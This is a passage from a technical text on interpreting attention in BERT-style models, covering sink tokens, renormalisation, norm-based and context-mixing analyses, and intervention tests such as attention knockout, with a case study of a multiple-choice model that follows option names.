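The remaining sink is often punctuation, since heads in BERT's last layers attend heavily to full stops and commas. Suppose that in the same 11-token sentence, a head gives [SEP] 0.60, [CLS] 0.02, the full stop 0.30 and each of the eight words 0.01. Removing [CLS] and [SEP] and renormalising the row gives the full stop 0.79 and each word 0.026. The map still has a vertical stripe, now in the full stop's column. Removing the full stop as well gives each word 0.125, which shows that the head attends equally to all eight words.

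*Integral Transformer* (2025) treats the two kinds of token alike and counts special tokens and punctuation as one category when it compares how models divide their attention. That is reasonable if both serve as sinks. But punctuation is part of the text, and sometimes it carries the structure that a head is following. *Opening the Black Box* fine-tuned BERT on nested lists of operations such as

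[MAX 2 3 [MIN 1 5 6 1 2] 1 [FIRST 1 4 2] 8]

where the brackets determine which operation applies to which numbers. In the early layers, the operators attended to their numbers, their neighbours and the brackets, and in layers 5 and 6 the numbers attended to the operator of their own sublist. A punctuation filter would delete the brackets from these maps and with them some of the evidence of how the model finds the boundaries. Braces and semicolons in program code raise the same issue.

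For ordinary prose, it helps to make the map both with and without punctuation. If the top word in each row stays the same and the content mass falls only slightly, the choice hardly matters. If the content mass falls from 0.38 to 0.08, as in the example with the full stop, readers should know about the drop.

The *Integral Transformer* analysis applies a softmax to its four category scores to make them sum to 1. A softmax would turn shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 into 0.38, 0.23, 0.20 and 0.20, which makes the categories look much more equal. Dividing each score by the total also makes them sum to 1 but keeps their proportions.

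### Merging word pieces

If the question is about whole words, the researcher should merge split words before ranking. For example, if a query token gives 0.10 to "flight", 0.08 to "##less" and 0.12 to "bird", then "bird" ranks first until the pieces are merged, which gives "flightless" a total of 0.18. A study of how the model handles word pieces should keep them separate.

The rule Clark and colleagues used, adding the columns of a word's pieces and averaging their rows, works well here. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, added both the columns and the rows, so the row of a two-piece word sums to 2 before any exclusion. Both rules give that row the same top word, because the sum is a multiple of the average, but summing the rows makes the split word count double in any calculation that combines rows.

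Merging word pieces should also come before renormalising. Adding columns gives the same result in either order, but averaging rows doesn't. Suppose "flight" gives 0.30 to "bird" and 0.10 to the other words, while "##less" gives 0.002 to "bird" and 0.018 to the others, with the rest of both rows on the sinks. Averaging the rows first and then renormalising gives "bird" 0.72. The reverse order gives it 0.43, because the row of "##less" then counts as much as the row of "flight", even though only 0.02 of its attention falls outside the sinks.

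The same thing happens when researchers average heads or layers. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of a model that processes images and text, averages the heads in each decoder layer. It then sets the beginning-of-sequence token's column to zero, rescales each row to sum to 1, and averages the layers. Heads with weak sinks dominate each layer's average, but every layer counts equally, even one that put nearly all its attention on the dropped token.

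### Rows as well as columns

Dropping the [SEP] column leaves the [SEP] row in the map. That row usually gives very little weight to the words, because [SEP] attends almost only to the [SEP] tokens. In the invented map of "the river froze", [SEP] gave each of the three words a weight of 0.01. Renormalising without [CLS] and [SEP] raises each weight to 0.33, which makes negligible attention look like a meaningful even spread. The row should be removed too, unless the question is about [SEP] itself.

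In the last layer of a classifier that reads only the final [CLS] vector, the [CLS] row is the only one that can affect the prediction. The other rows update tokens that [CLS] never attends to again. Removing the [CLS] row from the last-layer map would therefore leave only rows that have no effect on the prediction.

A study can keep a special token's row in the attention map and still drop a sink's column. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) does this for the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. The encoder uses a causal mask and produces its output at an end-of-text token, so the study plots the attention from that token to the rest of the text. It leaves out the start token, which it reports would have received between 0.35 and 0.40 of the attention after the softmax. The plots show scores before the softmax, so the remaining scores don't change when the start token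 is dropped and don't need renormalising.

### Whether to renormalise

If the only question is which word a row ranks first, renormalising makes no difference. It matters when researchers compare rows or heads. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, give an example with three rows, each with one sink and two words:

| Key token | Row p | Row q | Row r |
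|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| First word | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Second word | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

With the sink included, p is closer to r (cosine similarity 0.996) than to q (0.969). Dropping the sink and renormalising makes p and q identical and reduces the similarity of p and r to 0.47.

To see how often this happens, Papamichalis and Ruane drew 50,000 sets of three heads from each of ten pretrained models and asked which of two heads was closer to the third. Between 17% and 47% of the answers changed with the treatment of the sink, depending on the model and the measure. Two unrelated measures would disagree about half the time. Nine of the models were decoders. The tenth, an image encoder in which [CLS] received only 4% of the attention, had the lowest rates, 17% to 23%. The rates might differ for ordinary averages, because the study represented each head by a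 geometric mean of its rows, which raised the sink's share from 8% to 43% in the smallest decoder.

Papamichalis and Ruane also grouped base BERT's 144 heads with and without the sink, using the same kind of measure and clustering as Clark and colleagues. The two groupings agreed hardly better than chance, scoring 0.01 to 0.05 on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. The most prominent group, made up mainly of 68 heads that favour [SEP], mostly broke up without the sink. Papamichalis and Ruane call this group an artefact of the convention. That seems too strong as a claim about which heads attend to [SEP], since the heads do differ in this respect, but it is a fair warning against reading the group as evidence about relations between words.

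Neither including nor excluding the sink is better in general. Another test removed the 20% of heads that looked most redundant, judged either with the sink or without it, and measured the reduced model's perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model | All heads | Heads chosen with the sink | Heads chosen without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 |

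Ignoring the sink prevented a near-total failure in the Llama model but caused one in the Pythia model. At least in some decoders, the amount of attention a head gives the sink can evidently be informative about the head's role.

Renormalised weights are therefore the right choice for studying how a head divides its attention among the words, and raw weights for studying how much attention the words get in total. Papamichalis and Ruane recommend reporting sink mass and the entropy among the content tokens as two separate numbers. Rows A and B have the same entropy, 1.33, but their sink masses are 0.82 and 0.985.

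### How published studies handle it

Clark and colleagues took the word that received the most attention, other than the attending word itself, as each head's prediction. They note in a footnote that they ignored [SEP] and [CLS], and that this didn't significantly change the accuracy of most heads. This is possible even though [SEP] gets so much attention, because the accuracy for a relation counts only the words that take part in it. A head that links objects to verbs can direct every other word's attention to [SEP] without lowering its accuracy. The footnote implies that in most heads, when the top word was the right one, [SEP] and [CLS] rarely had more weight, but it doesn't identify the exceptions. Clark and colleagues also hid [SEP] in one of their drawings.

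Htut and colleagues excluded the special tokens of large BERT and RoBERTa to focus on attention between words. Their two methods depend on this exclusion in different ways. The first picks the word with the highest attention weight in each row, so renormalising the row cannot change the result. With this method, the best head of uncased BERT found the right link for 86.4% of objects, compared with 40.5% for a rule based on position and 12.9% for a BERT with random weights.

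The second method builds a complete grammatical tree with the largest possible total weight, so it compares weights from different rows. In the invented map, it would place the first "the" below "chased" rather than "tired", because the weights are 0.0075 and 0.000625 respectively. After renormalising, both weights are 0.042, so the choice is a tie. Htut and colleagues don't mention rescaling the rows after the exclusion, and anyone reproducing the trees would need to know whether they did.

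*Opening the Black Box* hid the special tokens and renormalised the remaining attention. In the nested list above, whose answer is 8, most of this remaining attention in layers 10 to 12 goes to the 8. The study notes that a reader could predict the model's answer from such maps, and it chose tasks with known solutions so that it could check such readings. The content mass would show whether the 8 also received much of the total attention.

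### What the tools offer

That study renormalises the weights, following a suggestion by Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2020), whose tool *exBERT* draws attention as curved lines. exBERT has a switch that hides the special tokens and renormalises the rest to make subtle patterns easier to see. With the switch on, a row like B would get lines as strong as those of row A. According to its documentation, exBERT treats every input as a single text, so it cannot show attention between the two halves of a BERT pair.

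BertViz's documentation describes filters for layers, heads and pairs of texts, but none for special tokens. The pair filter doesn't exclude them, because it sorts tokens by whether they come before or after the start of the second text. It therefore counts [CLS] and the first [SEP] as part of the first text, and the last [SEP] as part of the second.

BertViz accepts any attention weights in the right format along with a list of tokens, so users can prepare the map themselves. To drop a token, they delete its row, column and label. To hide the [CLS] column but keep the [CLS] row, they can set the column to zero instead. Removing [CLS] and the first [SEP] moves the start of the second text two positions earlier, so users also need to lower the start position they give the pair filter by two. Otherwise, the filter counts the first two tokens of the second text as part of the first.

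### If the special tokens matter to the model

*A Primer in BERTology* warns about relying only on attention between words, as this practice does, and names the work by Htut and colleagues as an example. If the special tokens do matter to the model, how serious the objection is depends on the conclusion being drawn from the map.

Some conclusions concern only how a head ranks words. If a head gives the verb more attention than any other word for most objects, that holds however much attention [SEP] receives, because excluding special tokens doesn't change the ranking of the remaining words by attention weight. The objection has little force against such conclusions, as long as nobody infers from them that the model relies on the head.

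It applies much more strongly to a claim that something is missing. Suppose [CLS] gives 0.2 of its attention to "cat" in one layer and "tired" gives 0.3 of its attention to [CLS] in the next. Information about "cat" can then reach "tired" even if no map shows a direct link between the two words. The *Primer* similarly argues that if [CLS] holds a summary of the sentence, part of the grammatical tree may be stored there, in which case researchers would not find the whole tree in attention between words.

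Htut and colleagues failed to find complete trees. Their trees from BERT were only slightly better than a chain in which each word depends on the one before it, even though they gave the algorithm the correct root. A hidden route through [CLS] is one possible reason, but there are others. According to the *Primer*, other researchers recovered grammatical links from the vectors of the words themselves. Attention between words also contains more grammar than you can find in any one head. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the weights between each pair of words in all the heads, together with standard word vectors. It found the right parent for 77% of words, compared with 34.5% for the best single head. The classifier never used attention to [CLS] or [SEP], so in this case the weights between words were enough for a good part of the tree. But it learned from labelled examples,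 so the result doesn't show that BERT uses the information this way.

A claim about how strongly a head acts on a word requires at least the content mass and the lengths of the value vectors. A claim about what produced a prediction requires an experiment on the model, because attention maps can't show this, with or without special tokens.

The objection also matters more in some parts of the model than in others. In pretrained BERT, the small gradients from layer 5 onwards make it fairly safe to drop [SEP] when the question is about predicting masked words. The evidence for dropping it is weaker in the first four layers and after fine-tuning.

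### When [CLS] carries information

[CLS] needs a separate decision because it can be both a sink and a summary, in different layers or even in the same one. In base BERT, it attracts attention as a key in the early layers and attends broadly as a query in the last layer, just before the next-sentence classifier uses it. You can therefore drop the [CLS] column in the early layers and still keep its row in the last one.

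Fine-tuned classifiers usually predict from the last-layer [CLS] vector. Kovaleva and colleagues examined the [CLS] row of the last-layer attention maps in several such models. In most tasks, [SEP] received the most attention. Punctuation marks received the most in the other three, which involve judging how similar two sentences are, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a sentence answers a question.

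A reader who wants to know which words matter to the classifier might hide [SEP] and punctuation in this row and renormalise. This ranks the remaining words in each head, but the ranking may rest on a very small share of the original attention. The [CLS] vector also enters the last layer with information from the previous eleven, which the residual stream carries past the attention step. A word with a small weight in this row may therefore have influenced [CLS] in a much earlier layer. The row is worth looking at, but it doesn't establish which words decided the answer.

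### What to report

A reader can only judge a map without special tokens if the caption or the method section states how the researcher made it:

- the tokens dropped, and whether punctuation is among them
- whether their rows went too, and whether the diagonal did
- how split words were merged
- whether the rows were renormalised, and whether this happened before or after averaging over heads, layers or texts
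- the content mass of every row shown, or its average and spread if there are too many rows
- the cut-off below which rows appear in grey

For a plot of rows A and B, one sentence would cover most of this: "We dropped the [CLS] and [SEP] columns, kept the full stop, and renormalised the rows; each row's content mass is shown at right, and rows with a content mass below 0.05 are in grey."

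## Weighting attention by the value vectors

Dropping [SEP] from an attention map is safe only if [SEP] contributes little to the head's output, which the attention weights alone can't show. Norm-based analysis keeps every token in the map but replaces its attention weight with the norm (length) of the vector it contributes to that output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and tested it on BERT.

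### From weights to lengths

After a head has added up its weighted value vectors, the layer multiplies the result by the head's own block of the output matrix, which turns 64 numbers into 768. Let $W^V$ and $b^V$ be the head's value matrix and its learned constant, and $W^O$ its block of the output matrix. With vectors written as rows, one function applies both matrices:

$$f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

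Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. The head's output, after the output matrix, is therefore

$$y_i = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\,(x_j W^V + b^V)\Big) W^O = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

Each key token supplies one vector in this sum, and norm-based analysis plots its length:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

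For a single head, this means multiplying each column of the attention map by the length of $f(x_j)$, which is the same for every query token. This can change how cells rank within a row, but not within a column.

The computation has five steps:

1. Run the model once, saving the attention weights and the vectors that enter each layer.
2. For each head, take out its value matrix, the constant and its block of the output matrix.
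3. Compute $f(x_j)$ for every key token.
4. Calculate the length of each $f(x_j)$.
5. Multiply column $j$ of the head's attention map by that length.

For a whole layer, the researcher has to add the weighted vectors from all the heads before taking the length, because vectors from different heads can cancel. In models that normalise a token's vector before the attention step, such as GPT-2, $f$ applies to the normalised vector.

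### Rows A and B again

Suppose that in the earlier invented map, $f(x)$ has a length of 0.5 for [SEP] and [CLS] and 5 for every other token.

| Key token | Length of $f(x)$ | Row A, weight | Row A, weighted length | Row B, weight | Row B, weighted length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| [CLS] | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Top word | 5 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
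| Each of the other eight tokens | 5 | 0.0075 | 0.0375 | 0.000625 | 0.003 |

In row A, "mouse" now ranks above [SEP], although [SEP] has almost seven times its attention weight. In row B, [SEP] still ranks first. "Cat" contributes a twelfth as much to "tired" as "mouse" does to "chased", a difference that disappeared in the renormalised map.

The rows no longer sum to 1. Row A totals 1.31 and row B 0.57. Dividing each row by its total would turn the lengths into shares but would also hide how much the head adds to each query token, so the unscaled lengths are usually better to plot.

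### What the lengths show in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to base BERT on Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia data, which has 992 sequences averaging 122 tokens. The length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around a head's mean, but in one head of layer 2 it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The weights reproduced the familiar sinks, while the weighted lengths for [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas were generally small. The tokens with the most attention tended to have the shortest vectors, as rank correlations between attention weight and vector length show:

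| Key token | Correlation |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| Other tokens | −0.06 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher weight always goes with a shorter vector. An appendix instead describes the calculation as a correlation between the weight and the weighted length. That description is hard to reconcile with the correlation reported for other tokens. Their vector lengths don't vary much, so their weighted lengths should rise almost in proportion to their weights, which would give a strong positive correlation.

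These results support the no-op account, because they show that [SEP] can receive a large attention weight in BERT and still contribute little to the output. But they compare total contributions by category, and a typical sequence has two [SEP] tokens and around 110 tokens that are neither special tokens nor full stops or commas. Suppose the two [SEP] tokens share 0.60 of the attention and have vectors of length 0.5, while the 110 others share 0.40 and have vectors of length 5. The [SEP] total is 0.30 and the other total is 2.0, yet each [SEP] contributes about eight times as much as the average other token. A [SEP] stripe can therefore remain visible in a norm-based map.

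Frequent words also have shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between a token's frequency rank, counted from the most frequent, and the length of $f(x)$. The correlation was still 0.69 without special tokens, full stops and commas, so the sinks don't explain it. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06, or 0.28 without those tokens. BERT evidently reduces the influence of common words mainly through their vectors, not their attention weights.

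### A test on word alignment

There is no ground truth for how much each token should contribute in BERT. Translation is a partial substitute, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-English translation model whose encoder and decoder each had six layers, with four heads per layer. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight, or the largest weighted length, and compared the result with human alignments.

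They read each English word's alignment either when the decoder produces the word or at the next step, when the decoder takes the word as input. The table shows the alignment error rate in percent (lower is better), averaged over five training runs.

| Step and layers | Attention weights | Weighted lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the word, average of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Producing the word, best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
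| Reading the word, average of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Reading the word, best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Weighted lengths did better than attention weights in every comparison. Their best score, 25.0 (lower is better), lies between those of two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). The gap at the reading step was wider in a second model with eight heads per layer, where weights scored 38.7 and lengths 26.3 in the best layer.

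Part of the advantage may come from how the test handled the end-of-sentence token, which was a sink in this model. Kobayashi and colleagues kept it among the candidates and counted a word aligned with it as unaligned, so the weight-based method missed the alignment whenever the sink had the largest weight. They note that earlier studies had probably removed this token, but they don't report error rates for weights without it. The test therefore shows that lengths are better than raw weights, but not that they are better than weights with the sink excluded.

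### Direction and cancellation

Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can almost cancel, and norm-based analysis would still show two large contributions. Take the 0.40 from [SEP] and the 0.60 from "mouse" in row A, leaving the other tokens aside. The output depends on the angle between them:

| Directions of the two vectors | Length of the output | Share of [SEP] along the output | Share of "mouse" along the output |
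|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| At right angles | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Opposite | 0.20 | −2.00 | 3.00 |

The last two columns use a measure from Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*. It takes the part of each weighted vector that lies along the output and divides it by the output's length:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert y_i\rVert}\, \cos\big(y_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

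These shares sum to 1, and a negative share means that the token's contribution opposes the output. The formula also works for a whole layer, with the combined output of all the heads in place of $y_i$.

In the decoder Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but supplied only 14% of the layer's output by this measure. To find out which factors matter most, Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated how much of the variation in contribution weights they could recover from only one or two of them:

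| Factors used | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 6% | 45% |
| Attention weight and length | 49% | 58% |
| Attention weight and direction | 31% | 83% |

The length of the value vectors helps more when the data include the sink, and their direction helps more among the other tokens. If BERT behaves the same way, norm-based analysis corrects the size of a sink well but ranks the words less well.

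They also tested the measures by setting the value vectors of highly ranked tokens to zero in four decoders. Contribution weights were better than weighted lengths at identifying the tokens that mattered most to the models' predictions, and attention weights were the worst. In the main test, they left the sinks' value vectors unchanged.

A short value vector can still matter. In Llama, the first token's value vector pointed slightly away from those of the other tokens, and shrinking it towards zero made the model's predictions steadily worse. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that this vector cancels the combined effect of many small attention weights. They tested only decoders, so it is uncertain whether [SEP] does the same in BERT.

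### From the head to the layer

So far the analysis leaves out the token's old vector in the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the analysis to include this vector and the normalisation that follows. They had to split the normalisation into one part per token. If the vector before normalisation is a sum $y = \sum_j y_j$, then

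$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a vector's components, $s$ is their standard deviation, $\odot$ is component-by-component multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Each part is divided by the standard deviation of the complete vector, so the parts add up exactly to the model's output.

The researchers then compared the length of the vector a token receives from all the other tokens with the length of the vector it keeps from itself. The mixing ratio is the first length divided by the sum of the two. The table gives the average ratio in percent.

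| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weighted lengths | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, with half assigned to the residual stream | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weighted lengths and the residual stream | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Weighted lengths, the residual stream and normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

In the fuller calculation, less than a fifth of a token's new vector comes from other tokens, and the resulting map is nearly diagonal. An attention map alone makes it look as if almost all of the vector comes from them. Other tokens contributed more to [MASK] in the middle and later layers, at 19% to 30%, which makes sense because BERT has to predict the hidden word from its context.

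The result also affects attention rollout, which assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally. In the earlier example, a sink that received half of every word's attention had 97% of the rollout after 12 layers. If attention supplied only 19% of each update, the sink's share would be about 70%, and allowing for its short value vector would lower that further.

### Later methods

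The 2021 extension leaves out the feed-forward network and the second normalisation in each layer, and later tests suggest that this matters. *GlobEnc* (2022) combined the scores across layers and compared them with gradient-based importance scores on three datasets. Weighted lengths alone had correlations of 0.43 to 0.47. Adding the residual stream and the first normalisation lowered the correlations to −0.21 to 0.08, and then adding the second normalisation raised them to 0.72 to 0.78. A more complete calculation can therefore give worse results if it stops partway through the layer.

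Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, found that the second normalisation made almost no difference to their method, ALTI. Outlier dimensions may explain the disagreement. Ordinary vector length is calculated from squared components, so a few extreme ones can dominate it. ALTI instead sums the absolute differences between a token's vector and the output, and scores the token higher when that sum is smaller.

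To test the use of distance separately, Ferrando and colleagues ran a version of ALTI with ordinary squared distances. They deleted the words that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in the probability of BERT's original answer. Distances did better on all four datasets, with average drops of 0.21 to 0.37, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 for the lengths from the 2021 extension.

Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), measures mixing across a whole layer without splitting the layer into parts. It sets one token's value vector to zero in every head, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much the other tokens' output vectors change. The test used sentences such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where the decisive word, "pictures", determines whether the missing word is "do" or "does". Attention weights were worse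 than random scores at highlighting the decisive word, and weighted lengths were much better. The 2021 extension suggested that BERT did not use that word, although BERT chose the right form 96% of the time. Value Zeroing rated the decisive word as more important than the other measures of mixing did.

All these scores describe vectors inside the model rather than the classifier's output. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) carries a separate vector for each input token through every layer and then through the classifier, which gives each token a positive or negative score for each possible answer. This also avoids rollout, which reduces each vector to a single number before combining the layers.

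The feed-forward network is the hard part to split by token because its activation function is not linear. *Why bother with geometry?* (2023) describes this as a major obstacle. Modarressi and colleagues divide the function's output by its input and multiply every token's part by the result. The parts then add up to the function's output, but they don't necessarily show how that output would change if a token were removed. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −4 to one unit. BERT's activation function turns the total of −1 into −0.16, and the method assigns 0.48 to the first token and −0.63 to the second. Without the second token, the output would be 3.00, a change of 3.16, which is about five times the size of that token's assigned share.

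More recent work mostly concerns models that generate text. *DePass* (2025) also splits each vector into one part per input token and carries the parts through to the score of a predicted word. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares its token scores with those of three other methods. One of these, Information Flow Routes, gives scores that are never negative and don't depend on which word the model predicts, so they can't be used to distinguish words that support a prediction from words that oppose it. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) divides the output of attention into a part along the token's own value vector and a part perpendicular to it, which separates changes in strength from changes in direction.

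### Choosing between lengths and exclusion

Weighted lengths are useful for studying what a head adds to a token. They let readers compare rows and heads without deciding in advance which tokens are sinks. This is especially useful for punctuation and [CLS], which are sinks in only some heads.

Exclusion is better than weighting for finding out which words a head attends to most. Suppose a noun gives 0.30 of its attention to "the", whose value vector has length 2, and 0.15 to a rarer word, whose value vector has length 5. The weighted values are 0.60 and 0.75, so the rarer word ranks first even though the head attends twice as much to "the". In a study of how nouns attend to their articles, weighting would obscure the pattern.

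Exclusion also needs only the attention weights, while norm-based analysis needs the model's parameters and the vectors that enter each layer. The extra computation is small for single heads. For a whole layer, storing the combined vector for every pair of tokens at four bytes per number takes about 50 megabytes with 128 tokens and 800 megabytes with 512. Processing one row at a time avoids most of this storage.

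The two methods also work well together. Before dropping [SEP], a researcher can compute its weighted length in each row and compare it with those of the words. If it is relatively small, the map without [SEP] leaves out little of the head's output, and the caption can report the lengths. If it is large, [SEP] should stay in the map.

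## Testing whether a visible pattern matters

A weighted length measures how much a token adds to a head's output, but later layers may not use that addition, or may cancel it. Even a clean attention map therefore supports only a hypothesis about what the model uses. Testing that hypothesis requires changing something inside the model and checking whether its predictions change.

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, ran such a test on four heads of the small decoder GPT-2 in which verbs attend to their subjects. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is ...", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, "bed" in this example. They scored the model from 0, if it treats the bed as the subject, to 1, if it treats the flower as the subject. The average score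 fell from 0.94 to 0.72. If these heads alone determined the subject, it should have fallen below 0.5.

The same intervention on four random heads had a surprisingly similar effect. Random heads had the larger effect in 12% of simulations when measured on the two test words, which is too often to call the original four heads special, but in only 3% when measured on all possible next words. The maps correctly show where the heads attend, but GPT-2 evidently has other ways to find the subject.

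### Gradients, head ablation and attention knockout

Gradients are the cheapest test, because one forward and one backward pass per input give an estimate for every attention weight. Clark and colleagues' test of [SEP] was of this kind. The estimate holds for small changes, which makes it least reliable for a strong sink. If a researcher blocks token $j$ and the softmax shares out its weight among the other tokens, the head's output changes by

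$$o'_i - o_i = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}}\,(o_i - v_j)$$

For a weight of 0.01, the fraction is about 0.01. For the [SEP] weights, it is 4 in row A (weight 0.80) and 49 in row B (weight 0.98).

Head ablation replaces a head's output with zero or with its average. Testing every head takes one run per head, or 144 for base BERT. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) removed BERT's heads starting with those estimated to be least important. Up to 40% could be removed without a noticeable loss in performance, which dropped sharply beyond that point. A head may still do something useful if removing it has little effect, since other heads may do the same work. Ablation also removes everything else the head does, so a large effect doesn't confirm that the pattern in the map matters.

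Attention knockout is the most direct test of a pattern because it removes only the chosen links. The researcher picks the query tokens, key tokens and layers, then sets the scores between those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The blocked weight moves to other tokens, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) points out, so some of the effect may come from the extra weight on those tokens. That study of decoders compares each knockout with two controls, one that blocks links to an unrelated term and one that repeats the knockout 100 times on random heads.

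Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested BERT this way on sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", where the model has to prefer "goes" to "go". They set the blocked weights to zero without rescaling the rest, so the other tokens received no extra weight. Blocking attention from [MASK] to the subject lowered accuracy by about 10%, and blocking attention from every token to the subject lowered it by up to 40%. Much of the information about number therefore reached [MASK] indirectly, through other tokens, and the [MASK] row of an attention map does not show that route. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect, so a knockout usually needs to cover several layers.

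Some prominent patterns are dispensable. *SparseBERT* (2021) reports that a base BERT did about as well as the original on a set of language tasks when its tokens couldn't attend to themselves, which leaves the main diagonal of its heatmaps empty. Training may have compensated for the missing links, so this doesn't show that a model that has already been trained could lose them without harm.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

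In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions, which means that none of those sets can be the explanation for the prediction.

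In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a test has to involve the whole model. They proposed four checks, including comparisons with uniform weights and with the variation between training runs. The alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, which suggests the learned weights contain something the alternatives lack. Their tests used recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, so the results don't transfer directly to a model with 144 heads.

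*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which input tokens mattered should use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied whether attention helps people trust and rely on a model appropriately. They considered only tasks where attention weights correlate well with importance, and still concluded that attention doesn't work as an explanation. The 2019 papers used a different standard, which concerned the model and not its users.

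*Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, described the debate as unlikely to end soon, and researchers still disagree about what "explanation" means. It is much less controversial that a large weight alone doesn't establish that a token affected the prediction. Researchers can measure how well the weights predict the result of an intervention, and a recent preprint reports such a measurement in an encoder.

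### How Laya reads its answer options

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studies Laya, a 421-million-parameter model built on ModernBERT-large that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. In the input, each option has a [MASK] token followed by a short name and a description. The model computes the option's score from the vector at its [MASK] token.

In layer 0, the first of 28, the [MASK] tokens put about 88% of their attention on [MASK] tokens, themselves included. This attention adds the same content to every option, even though the map looks as if the model begins by comparing them. All the [MASK] tokens enter the layer with the same vector, and ModernBERT's rotary embeddings affect only queries and keys, so the tokens' value vectors are the same too. The other 12% was enough for a simple classifier to recognise an option's name from its [MASK] vector after this layer with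 at least 90% accuracy.

To test whether Laya follows names or descriptions, Khan and colleagues moved each name onto the next option's description. For example, if "technical" comes before the description of billing problems, a model that follows descriptions should choose "technical" for a complaint about a bill. Their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the familiar name and the wrong description for 66.9% of 320 questions. They then blocked different parts of the [MASK] tokens' attention in layers 14 to 17. The shares in the table are averages over all layers.

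| Attention blocked from each [MASK] token | Share of its attention | Name-following errors | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| To its own option's name and colon | 8.2% | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| To its own option's description | 3.7% | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| To the question | 24.9% | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| To the text and the closing separator | 23.1% | 67.5% | 90.3% |

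The links that mattered received little attention. The question, the text and the separator together received almost half of the attention, but blocking them in these layers changed almost nothing. Even when Khan and colleagues blocked the text and the separator in all 28 layers, accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.3%. The [MASK] tokens evidently don't need to attend to the text directly, probably because the representations of each option's words already contain the relevant information.

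The choice of test questions mattered as much as the choice of links. When the questions use the original names, the name and the description point to the same answer, so the model can lose either one and still do well. A researcher who measured only ordinary accuracy would have concluded that Laya hardly uses the names.

A low error rate can similarly hide a link between the names and the model's output. Khan and colleagues trained another version on examples with altered names, and its rate of name-following errors was only 11.2%. When they blocked its attention to the descriptions, the rate rose to 55.9%. This version still used the names, but the descriptions normally had more influence on its output.

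### What the attention weights predicted

Khan and colleagues also compared attention to the names with the effect of blocking it. Across 13 windows of four layers each, blocking tended to reduce errors more in windows with more attention to the names (rank correlation 0.73). This is suggestive at best, because there were few windows and neighbouring ones shared two layers.

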